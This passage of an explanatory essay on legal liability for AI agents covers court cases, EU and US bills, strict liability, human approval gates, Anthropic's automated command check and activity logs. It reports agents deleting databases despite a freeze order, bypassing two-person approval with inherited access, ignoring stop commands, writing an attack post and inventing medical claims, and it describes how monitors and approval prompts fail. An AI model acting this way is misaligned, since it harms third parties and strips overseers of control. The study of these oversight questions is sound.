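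The case is still at an early stage. In May 2025 the court conditionally certified the age claims, which allows other older applicants to join (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The law firm Duane Morris notes that the June 2026 decision was not a final ruling on the merits, so no court has found that the tools discriminate.

*Mobley* makes it harder for an employer and its software supplier to escape liability by blaming each other. But the decision depends on statutes that count an employer's agents as employers, and ordinary negligence law has no such definition. So the supplement customer could not sue the developer merely because the seller had delegated its advertising to the developer's product.

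### The developer as maker of a defective product

The customer could instead argue that the agent was a defective product. The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the design was defective.

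Under this distinction, the supplement customer would do better to complain that the developer sold an agent that could send medical claims to thousands of people without any check, not just that the email was false. Many US courts require the plaintiff to propose a safer design, and the customer could propose a filter for unsupported health claims.

Holding the developer liable for a defective agent makes sense because the developer makes the design choices once for every customer. But no developer can eliminate every error. If the best available agent still invents a medical trial once in 10,000 campaigns, the resulting false advertisement alone doesn't prove a defect.

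The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes the claim easier. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A developer remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce, and cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

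The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not harm to someone's reputation or purely financial losses such as Heyneman's bill. A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has opted out of that defense.

How the directive applies to false information is also uncertain. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive likewise excludes information itself. The supplement agent's developer could argue that the email was just bad advice. The customer could reply that the agent itself was the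 defective product. The customer's argument seems stronger, because the newspaper only carried the error, whereas the agent generated it. No court has ruled on this under the new directive.

### Users, terms of service and misuse

The case for holding users accountable is strongest when they dictated the harmful content or deliberately evaded a safeguard. Developers' terms of service usually prohibit unlawful uses and make users responsible for checking the system's output. xAI relied on such terms when it sued a man over images he had allegedly made with Grok.

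But terms of service bind only the people who agreed to them. The supplement customer never accepted the developer's terms and can still sue the developer, which might then try to recover the money from the seller. Typing "raise sales" into a sales agent isn't misuse, and even misuse doesn't always excuse a product's maker, who is generally expected to allow for misuse that is foreseeable.

Professionals who use AI arguably owe more care than other users. Yao compares them to a lawyer who relies on a forensic accountant and must question advice that is obviously wrong. By this comparison, the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case of the invented court decisions, would bear most of the fault if the program had labeled the citations as unverified. If it had presented them as real authorities retrieved from a database, the developer might share the fault. Prescription drug law offers a precedent,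 since a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may not have to warn the patient.

The danger is that developers could transfer all the responsibility to users by adding a warning to every answer, and users would soon stop reading the warnings. Yao's approach partly avoids this by requiring both a general caution and information that a professional can use to check the answer, such as its source.

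### Shared fault

A court can divide fault between the seller and the developer. Suppose the customer's illness costs $100,000. A jury might assign half the fault to the seller, 30 per cent to the developer and 20 per cent to the customer for stopping prescribed tablets without asking a doctor. Under *comparative fault*, the award falls to $80,000.

If the seller is bankrupt, the amount the customer can collect depends on state law in the US. Under *joint and several liability*, the customer can collect the full $80,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover $50,000 from the seller. Under *several liability*, the developer owes only $30,000 and the customer loses the rest. Joint and several liability protects the customer, but it also makes a large developer cover the share of any small business that uses its product and can't pay. The rule could matter more to the customer than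 the exact percentages of fault.

### Comparing the agent to a contractor or an employee

Yao tries to guide courts by comparing AI agents to human workers under the *control test* from agency law. Someone who directs both what a worker does and how is normally an employer and is vicariously liable for the worker's wrongs. If the hiring party specifies only the result, the worker is an *independent contractor*, and the hiring party is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.

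Yao compares joint planning, in which the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, to hiring a contractor. A user who asks for a speaking slot controls only the result, so on this view the user should not automatically be responsible for a sponsorship deal the agent uses to get it. Responsibility should instead fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent unrestricted abilities.

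Yao applies the doctrine of *frolic and detour* to drift, in which the agent's steps lose their connection to the user's goal. If a delivery driver leaves the route briefly to buy lunch and hits someone, that is a detour and the employer is still liable. If the driver takes the van to visit friends in another city, the employer is usually not liable, because the driver is "on a frolic of his own", as an English judge put it in *Joel v Morison* (1834). Yao regards a drifting AI agent as on a "computational frolic", which ends the user's responsibility and makes the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

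These comparisons better explain why the user might be released than why the developer should pay. If the law releases the driver's employer, the victim can still sue the driver, and if it releases a contractor's client, the victim can still sue the contractor, who can buy insurance and include the cost in the price. Nobody can sue the software, so if the law releases the user, the victim has no one to sue unless there is a separate reason to hold the developer liable. The driver comparison doesn't provide one, because a driver's frolic does not make the driving school liable.

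Yao would hold the developer liable for drift because a system that can abandon the user's goal without checking back is defective. This may be right, but it is an argument about product design and doesn't depend on the concept of a frolic. It also sets a very demanding standard, because no current developer can guarantee that its agent will never drift. For joint planning, Yao compares the developer to a company that gives a contractor dangerous tools and sets no limits on their use. That company would be liable for its own carelessness, which the victim would still have to prove.

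Another possible reason to hold the developer responsible is that it is the contractor. If a company runs an agent on its own servers for a fee, its customer has in effect hired the company to do a job, and the company should answer for how it does it. This reason applies less well to software that people run themselves. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh switched among models from several companies, and none of those companies had agreed to do work for him.

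The control test also gives sellers a reason to supervise their agents less. A seller who reviews every email looks like an employer, while one who types a two-word instruction and leaves the agent unsupervised looks like a contractor's client. Existing law limits this problem for human contractors by making clients liable if they choose a contractor carelessly or commission especially dangerous work. Courts would need similar exceptions for AI agents, and a seller who lets untested software write health advertising should probably fall within one.

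### What California's AB 316 removes

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) removes only the defense that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still raise "any other affirmative defense", including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

An earlier version of the bill had only the prohibition. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The Senate added the exceptions on 2 September 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), which still listed both groups as opponents.

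The supplement seller can therefore still show that the agent had written 500 accurate emails before the lie, so nobody could have expected it, or that the developer had tested the agent badly. A jury will hear much of the same evidence about the agent's autonomy, but only to decide foreseeability and fault. Since software is presumably not a "person or entity", the jury should not be able to reduce the customer's award by assigning, say, 40 per cent of the fault to the agent.

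Under AB 316, the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no defendant who had successfully used the prohibited defense, and it cited Air Canada as an example of one who had tried. The law therefore rules out a defense that was already failing, and its main benefit may be that plaintiffs no longer have to argue against it.

### The federal proposals

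Members of Congress have put forward at least four proposals on who should answer for AI systems. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would answer | Main condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | A defective product, poor warning or broken warranty | Introduced in 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers | Hacking, plus knowledge or inadequate safeguards | Introduced in October 2026 |
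| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm, even if they took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | A model's unintended action against a third party | Discussion draft |

The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle the threshold dispute in *Garcia* by classifying AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Injured people and state attorneys general could sue developers in federal court. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable.

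Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. Other deployers would normally leave the case. But if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would have to stand in for it and could then seek repayment. This protects victims of foreign or bankrupt developers. It also seems to let a careless deployer out of the federal case as long as the developer can pay, since failing to read an agent's emails is neither modification nor intentional misuse.

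Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, after the summer's hacking incidents. On the morning of 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) described the bill as upcoming, and Graham (2026) reported its introduction later that day in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

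The developer provision would be a major change, because current hacking law requires someone to intend the access. Murphy said executives could go to prison. Critics can fairly object to imprisoning people for something they should have known but didn't, a standard criminal law uses sparingly. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not help the supplement customer.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is broader. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, reports a similar clause on unintended actions in the SAFE AI Act draft. The SAFE AI Act draft has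 one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration agrees that developers should be liable but prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. On 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

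This approach is appealing because regulators don't have to predict what agents will do or prescribe how to build them. Developers usually know their systems better than officials do, and the prospect of paying for harm gives them a reason to use that knowledge.

But the threat works only if courts will hold someone liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Victims must also find out what happened to them. 葉 recounts that Senator Ruben Gallego complained about the lack of mandatory reporting at the Senate hearing on rogue agents. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to prevent harm, but also to keep quiet about it afterwards. A duty to report incidents would therefore make the administration's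 approach work better.

### The argument over strict liability

Proposals such as the CLAIM Act would make developers pay without proof of carelessness. To see what this would change, it helps to start with a well-known formula for negligence from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

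*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an agent sends a dangerous medical claim in one campaign out of 100,000, and each claim causes $200,000 of harm. The expected loss is $2 per campaign. If a medical reviewer would cost $50 per campaign, a developer is not careless for going without one, and the harmed customer bears the whole $200,000. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under strict liability, the developer would pay the customer and could recover the cost by charging about $2 more per campaign. Desai's *'Strict liability'* makes a similar point about moving the risk from the public to companies that hope to make fortunes from AI.

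Strict liability also makes cases easier to prove. The customer would not need to show what tests a careful developer would have run, which is hard when most of the evidence is in the developer's files. But the customer would still have to prove that the agent caused the harm, which could be difficult for someone who was already ill.

The law professors Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in 1972 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. The developer is clearly best placed to do this for a model's general tendency to invent evidence, because it can retrain the model once for all its customers. The seller may be better placed to do it for a particular false claim, since the seller knows that nobody ever tested the supplement and could read the email in a minute. If the developer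 always paid all the damages, sellers would have less reason to check. Letting developers recover part of the money from careless deployers would reduce this problem without requiring the seller's customer to prove who was at fault.

Opponents of strict liability worry most about small firms and innovation. A large judgment that a company like Google would barely notice could bankrupt a start-up, so strict liability might leave the market to the largest developers. Insurance can spread the risk, and Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell AI liability policies. But premiums may be high while insurers have little data on how often agents cause harm. Developers also receive only part of the benefit their agents bring to society. If they had to pay for all the harm, they might withhold some agents that do more good than harm.

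This last argument is weaker than it looks for an agent that sells things. If a sales agent earns too little to cover the injuries it causes, its profits depend partly on strangers paying for those injuries. The argument is stronger for a research tool whose developer earns nothing from it, and a legislature could reasonably exempt such tools or cap their developers' liability.

Even strict liability cannot fully compensate victims if the loss exceeds everything the developer owns. A company that can lose at most $50 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $5 billion disaster than a $50 million one. Yao accepts that mandatory insurance or a no-fault compensation fund may suit such cases better than an inquiry into who was responsible.

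## Agent design and human oversight

Developers and deployers decide what an agent may do without approval, which largely determines whether a person or the agent will choose a harmful step. Suppose two supplement sellers use the same model and give it the same instruction to raise sales. One seller's agent can only write drafts, while the other's can also send email. Both agents invent the same clinical trial. The first seller finds the claim in a draft and can delete or adopt it, but the second seller's agent emails it to customers before anyone else has read it.

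*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 695 reported failures by how much the system did between points of human involvement. It rates 453 as low autonomy and 242 as high. All twelve kinds of failure occurred at both levels, but the user's options differed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist, the journalist could close the window. A company founder learned that Replit's coding agent had deleted his database only after it happened. The paper concludes that what users can see, stop and undo depends on the setup as well as the model. Its cases come from public databases, so the counts can't show how common each failure is.

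A product's category therefore depends on how it is configured. In Yao's terms, an agent that waits after every step is close to a pure tool, but it becomes a partner in joint planning when it runs to the end unattended. Under internet law, a feature that emails the seller's own text unchanged is probably a neutral tool, but it stops being one if a setting lets it add medical claims.

### What each control does

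| Control | Effect on the supplement agent | Who chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can draft emails but not send them | The seller chooses whether anything goes out |
| Spending cap | It can spend only $500 | The agent still chooses what to buy and what to claim |
| Preview | It displays the finished email first | The seller, if the claim is visible and the seller reads it |
| Confirmation gate | It waits for a "yes" before emailing customers | The seller chooses the mailing, but perhaps not the claim |
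| Renewed consent | It must ask each week whether to continue | The seller chooses to go on, knowing the results so far |
| Autonomous mode | It sends without asking | The seller chooses the risk and the agent chooses the email |

Narrow permissions are the most dependable of these controls because they work even if the user is distracted and the model doesn't follow its instructions. A typed rule is much weaker. The founder in the Replit case had ordered a freeze on all changes, and the agent deleted the database anyway. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. The founder's order is still good evidence that he did not choose the deletion.

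Permissions can also be broader than they look. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. It used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed deletion, a power that probably nobody had decided to give the agent.

Spending caps protect only money that passes through the agent. In the Davos case, the harmful step was a message agreeing to a sponsorship, so a limit on Heyneman's payment card would not have stopped it. To cap commitments, a system would have to recognize promises in ordinary prose, which is harder than adding up card payments.

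A confirmation gate is most justified when a step is irreversible or affects someone else. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was exploring a booking system and removed another member from a waiting list to test what it could do. When the user asked it to reverse this, it could not restore the member's place. The user could not accept that risk on the other member's behalf, as they reasonably could with a risk to their own files.

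Requiring human approval for individual actions does little to stop problems that build up gradually. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business run by Anthropic's Claude talked the agent into discounts, free goods and eventually prices of zero, until the business went broke. No single sale would have looked like a decision to bankrupt it. If the agent had needed the owners' permission to continue each week, and had sent them the accounts with each request, they would have had a much better chance to decide whether to let it go on.

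A user who turns on an autonomous mode gives up some of these chances in advance. Yao would let a developer cite that choice in its defense against the user only if the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Even if the seller's choice met those conditions, it can't waive the supplement customer's claim, because the customer never turned the mode on.

### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

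Yao turns several of these controls into a standard of care for developers. Three of its four parts concern how the agent behaves during a run:

- *Constraint verification gates* make the agent describe a planned act and obtain approval if the act is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences.
- *Epistemic transparency* means displaying sources, confidence and known gaps when someone might rely on the output for an important decision.
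- *Runtime grounding* means checking during a long run that the agent still serves the user's goal. A developer could require fresh permission, use a separate evaluator, limit the number of tool calls or check sources before the agent makes factual claims.

Yao sees early forms of this standard in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both have settings that require approval for riskier operations, and Codex can also run in a restricted environment. But these controls mainly target technical risk. They may require approval before the agent deletes a folder but not before it sends an email accepting a debt.

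Anthropic has since narrowed that gap with an automated check, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The check has more than twenty rules for blocking actions, including destroying data, sending internal data outside, weakening security and bypassing review on shared systems. It also treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" of a program does not authorize deleting the copies that colleagues share. This is close to the legal question of who chose a step, except that the software checks this before the step happens.

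The rules still protect computers and data better than reputations or health. They might not have stopped MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, because publishing a post on its operator's blog destroys nothing, leaks no secrets and bypasses no review. The rule about unauthorized choices might have caught the post, but the operator had told the agent to blog, so the check could easily have treated the post as part of its assigned task.

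Coding agents are more transparent because a programmer can often read the exact command and test the result. The supplement seller can't test a sentence about blood pressure in the same way. A useful preview would have to show that nothing the seller supplied supports the words "clinically proven". Without that information, the seller may be unable to judge what they are approving at the verification gate.

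Runtime grounding is the weakest match. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent returns to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it would not catch one like the vending agent if each discount was within its permissions.

Yao presents the standard as easy for courts to apply, since an agent either has these features or lacks them. But an agent can have a gate that is useless in practice. Yao acknowledges that users may stop paying attention to gates and calls for experiments. The available measurements suggest that this inattention is a serious problem.

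### How often people read what they approve

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy also measured how people supervise Claude Code. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rose above 40 per cent among experienced users, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a third-party summary. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

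These users may have moved from approving each step to watching the agent run and intervening when something looks wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but it only works when there is time to intervene. The PocketOS agent's deletion took nine seconds, so nobody watching could realistically have stopped it.

People rarely refuse permission prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of them. Most commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users would catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

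Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that it allowed, which leaves 110 dangerous commands that neither would have stopped.

There is reason for caution because Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and because the testers were not working on their own code and so had less to lose than real users. Still, repeated prompts seem to train people to click, since low stakes alone do not easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

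Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of whole plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste. Still, a person can't easily reject a plan for a reason without reading it, and a plan shows them where the work is going better than the fortieth command does. An agent probably gives users more control over the work by asking less often, about decisions they can understand, than by asking about everything.

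Requiring a person to approve an agent's commands only sometimes means that the person decides what the agent does. A tester who clicks through a dangerous command out of habit, after approving fifty harmless ones, has formally authorized it without really deciding to run it.

Many users turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. In August, the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on several paid plans, although users can choose another mode. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

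This change probably prevents harm, but it also leaves people choosing fewer of the agent's steps. When the check allows a command, no person has approved it, and the default rules for allowing it are Anthropic's. The developer therefore has a larger part in the decision to run the command than it did when a user clicked "yes", which could matter if a court later asks who made that decision.

Automated checks can also misinterpret consent. When the check in Anthropic's earlier tests wrongly allowed a command, it had usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a code submission does not authorize overwriting its history. An agent's developer can make a similar mistake in court by treating an old or general approval as consent to everything the agent did afterward.

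The evidence from actual use also favors the automated check, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the check may not be the cause of the difference.

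### Who stood between the system and the person harmed

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, mainly to find out whether the companies had warned investors about the risks. Its coding instructions also include a question about who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed, with four possible answers apart from "unknown".

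| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | The act took effect without anyone able to review or stop it |
| Human on the loop | The system acted while a person watched and could intervene |
| Human in the loop | A person approved or carried out each decision |
| Human support | A person acted, using the system as a tool |

The instructions define oversight more strictly than companies often do. The victim never counts as the human in the loop, so it doesn't matter that the supplement customer could have doubted the email. A company that applies an automatic rule to every case doesn't count either, unless a person reviews each one. If Claude Code's automated check allowed a mailing while nobody was watching, the mailing would be classed as out of the loop. It would be classed as in the loop if the seller approved it unread, because the levels depend on whether someone approved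 the mailing, not on how carefully they looked.

Allmendinger and colleagues do not report how many incidents fell into each level. They do report where the harm first arose, which was the system's own output or behavior in 1,107 incidents, people's use of the system or contact with it in 472, and wider effects on society in 315. They left seven incidents out of this comparison. These figures can't substitute for the missing counts, because a system might produce a false report that three managers approve before it hurts anyone, and the incident could still be among the 1,107. The sample also covers AI of every kind, including Tesla's cars, and excludes companies that did not file with the regulator.

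Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring whether someone could have intervened. They found 60 incidents in which the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop it, and 54 of these involved high autonomy. In another 42 incidents, someone tried to stop the system or hand control to a person and failed. In one of them, a Meta director of AI alignment watched an agent begin deleting her email. She sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and the agent deleted more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the program.

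An organization may intend to require human approval and still fail to enforce it. A financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records because the firm had no checkpoint before that operation. Amazon's Kiro coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve production changes. It then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A policy requiring human approval is of little use if the agent can act with the approver's permissions.

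### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator with little control may take the blame and so protect the technology and the organization behind it. She named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to believe it had closed. The light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, although they had been relying on misleading information.

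The supplement seller could be in the same position if the approval screen leaves out the text of the email. The seller's click would then give the developer a record of approval for a false claim the seller never saw. If a developer knows that its users catch only about one dangerous request in seven, adding another approval prompt may shift blame to users more than it prevents harm. A court that treated the click as a complete defense would reward the developer for designing a poor approval screen.

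A human supervisor can deserve some of the blame for harm an agent causes. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She could have watched the road and braked, so she was partly responsible. Federal investigators also faulted Uber for failing to guard against inattention, which is a predictable effect of supervising a car that usually drives itself.

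Elish's idea therefore fits best where the interface hid the danger or gave the person no time to respond, and less well where users had a clear warning and an easy alternative. A user who starts every session with all checks off, and understands what that means, has chosen to take the risk, even if the agent chose which actions to take.

### The incentive to see less

Companies can reduce their exposure by building better controls, but some legal rules give them a reason to build fewer. Perplexity avoided Amazon's hacking claim partly because its servers never connected to Amazon's. The law firm Wilson Sonsini therefore advises agent companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and third-party websites. *Bouck* may also discourage companies from reviewing advertisements. If review software gives a company knowledge of an advertisement's contents, a company that reviews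 nothing can more easily claim ignorance. Prodigy faced a similar problem in *Stratton Oakmont*, where screening some messages made it responsible for the rest.

A developer that took this logic far enough would run its agent entirely on users' computers, collect no information and leave every safeguard to the users. It would then look much more like the maker of a word processor, but it would be late to learn that its agent had begun paying fraudulent websites, since each user would see only one bad purchase.

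The advice about servers does not require a company to give up oversight. Perplexity could have used the screenshots its servers received to spot a suspicious purchase and require confirmation. Its legal advantage came from who connected to the store, not from being unable to see the purchase. Some tension remains, because Wilson Sonsini also tells companies to ask who ultimately controls the tool, and a company that often intervenes may find it harder to argue that the user does.

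A defendant whose agent looks neutral under one statute may still face other claims, and in a negligence case the main complaint may be that a safeguard was missing. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) advise defendants that evidence of the agent's limited authority, approval gates and testing is more useful than pointing to its autonomy. The advice is sensible, but they cite no decided case involving an agent in which a defendant won with such evidence.

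The best reply is that a developer's not knowing what its model wrote doesn't make the material someone else's. Refusing to look at outgoing email might help the developer against a claim that requires knowledge, but its model would still have written the words "clinically proven".

For claims that require knowledge, the incentive remains. A broad reading of *Bouck* would imply that Anthropic knows the contents of every command its automated check processes, and so would penalize the company for using a check that catches far more than its users do. Legislatures have fixed similar problems. Section 230 removed the penalty that *Stratton Oakmont* had attached to screening. The EU's Digital Services Act provides that a service does not lose its protection solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A comparable rule for agents could provide that a safety check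 gives a company knowledge only of what the check flags.

### Oversight rules in the EU and Singapore

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These include systems used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires deployers to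 assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. An ordinary sales agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 14 would do little for the supplement customer even once it applies.

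Article 14 of the EU AI Act sensibly focuses on what a supervisor can do instead of just requiring one to be present, but it sets no measure of whether that supervision works. Making supervisors aware of automation bias may not help much after they have approved fifty harmless requests, and a provider could satisfy much of the article's wording with an interface that works badly.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organizations to assess an agent's risks before using it, limit its tools and access, make particular people responsible for it, and explain its abilities to users. It also advises them to identify which steps need human approval, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones such as making payments or permanently deleting data.

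The framework does not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Lee and colleagues note that a separate paper by the same authority examines how developers, deployers and users might share responsibility, but does not prescribe one answer. The framework is more practical than Article 14 on approval, because it recommends regularly auditing whether human oversight works. A deployer could do this by occasionally inserting a simulated dangerous request, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how many people refuse it.

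## Activity logs as evidence of who chose what

In the food supplement example, the customer's email containing a false medical claim would look the same whether the seller dictated the claim, the model invented it, the developer's standing instructions called for it, or a stranger planted it on a web page. Witnesses are little help because nobody watched the run, and the seller and the developer each have a reason to blame the other. Running the agent again wouldn't show where the claim came from either, because the same instruction can produce a different advertisement each time. A court that wants to know who chose the claim therefore needs an *activity log*, the time-stamped record of the original run.

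### What the log has to contain

Yao wants the log to record the user's inputs, the agent's outputs, tool calls and intermediate reasoning, and any changes in the system's state. Many existing logs contain something like this but omit details a court would need.

The log needs to include the full text of every instruction the model received, including the developer's standing instructions, which the user may never see, and the version of any memory or personality file the agent used that day. For MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, a copy of the personality file saved at each run would have shown when its more combative lines appeared.

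The log also needs to record the settings and permissions in force at each step, and the exact version of the model. A developer may replace the model several times before a case reaches court, and tests on the new version would be weak evidence about the old one.

For each tool call, the log should contain what the agent sent and what came back. If the agent read a web page, the log should contain the page as the agent received it, not just the address, because the page's owner can change the text afterwards. An investigator looking for planted instructions needs that copy, including any text that a human visitor would not have seen.

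Finally, the log should identify who approved a step, when, and what the screen showed them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* makes a similar point about companies that offer an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and show what that person had authority to decide and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

A log can also be evidence about the user. In *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, Yao would check whether the lawyers had asked ChatGPT to confirm the citations instead of looking them up elsewhere.

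### A specimen log

Suppose the supplement agent has to ask for approval before it emails customers. A shortened log might look like this.

| Time | Entry | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Model version, standing instructions and permissions saved; email needs approval | What the agent was set up to do | That the seller understood the settings |
| 09:02 | Seller's instruction: "Raise sales. Budget $500." | The seller did not dictate the claim here | That the seller hoped for an honest advertisement |
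| 09:06 | Rival's page opened; full text saved, with no mention of blood pressure | The claim did not come from this page | That the rival's page was accurate |
| 09:14 | Draft saved: "clinically proven to lower blood pressure". Stated reason: "health claims convert well" | When the claim entered the draft | That the stated reason produced the claim |
| 09:15 | Screen: "Send campaign to 4,000 customers?" Approved after two seconds | The seller's account authorized the mailing, and the screen left out the claim | That the seller personally clicked, or knew of the claim |
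| 09:16 | Email tool called; 4,000 messages accepted | The agent sent the advertisement | That a particular customer read it or fell ill because of it |

Identifying who chose the claim requires comparing log entries. The words "clinically proven" appear in the 09:14 draft but in nothing the model had received before it. If the log is complete, the system supplied those words. Readers can also use these entries to answer most of Yao's four questions for sorting a harmful step, such as whether the agent had permission to take it.

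But this conclusion depends on what is absent from the earlier entries, so a single gap in the log could make a claim that the developer or the seller chose look like the model's invention. If the developer withheld the standing instructions from the log, those instructions might contain the phrase. If the agent had a memory of last month's campaign, the seller might have asked for the claim then.

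The two-second approval is strong evidence that the seller didn't study the email. The saved screen is even stronger evidence, because it shows that the seller could not have read the claim there. An approval after two minutes would have proved much less, since the seller may have been doing something else in that time.

### The model's own explanation

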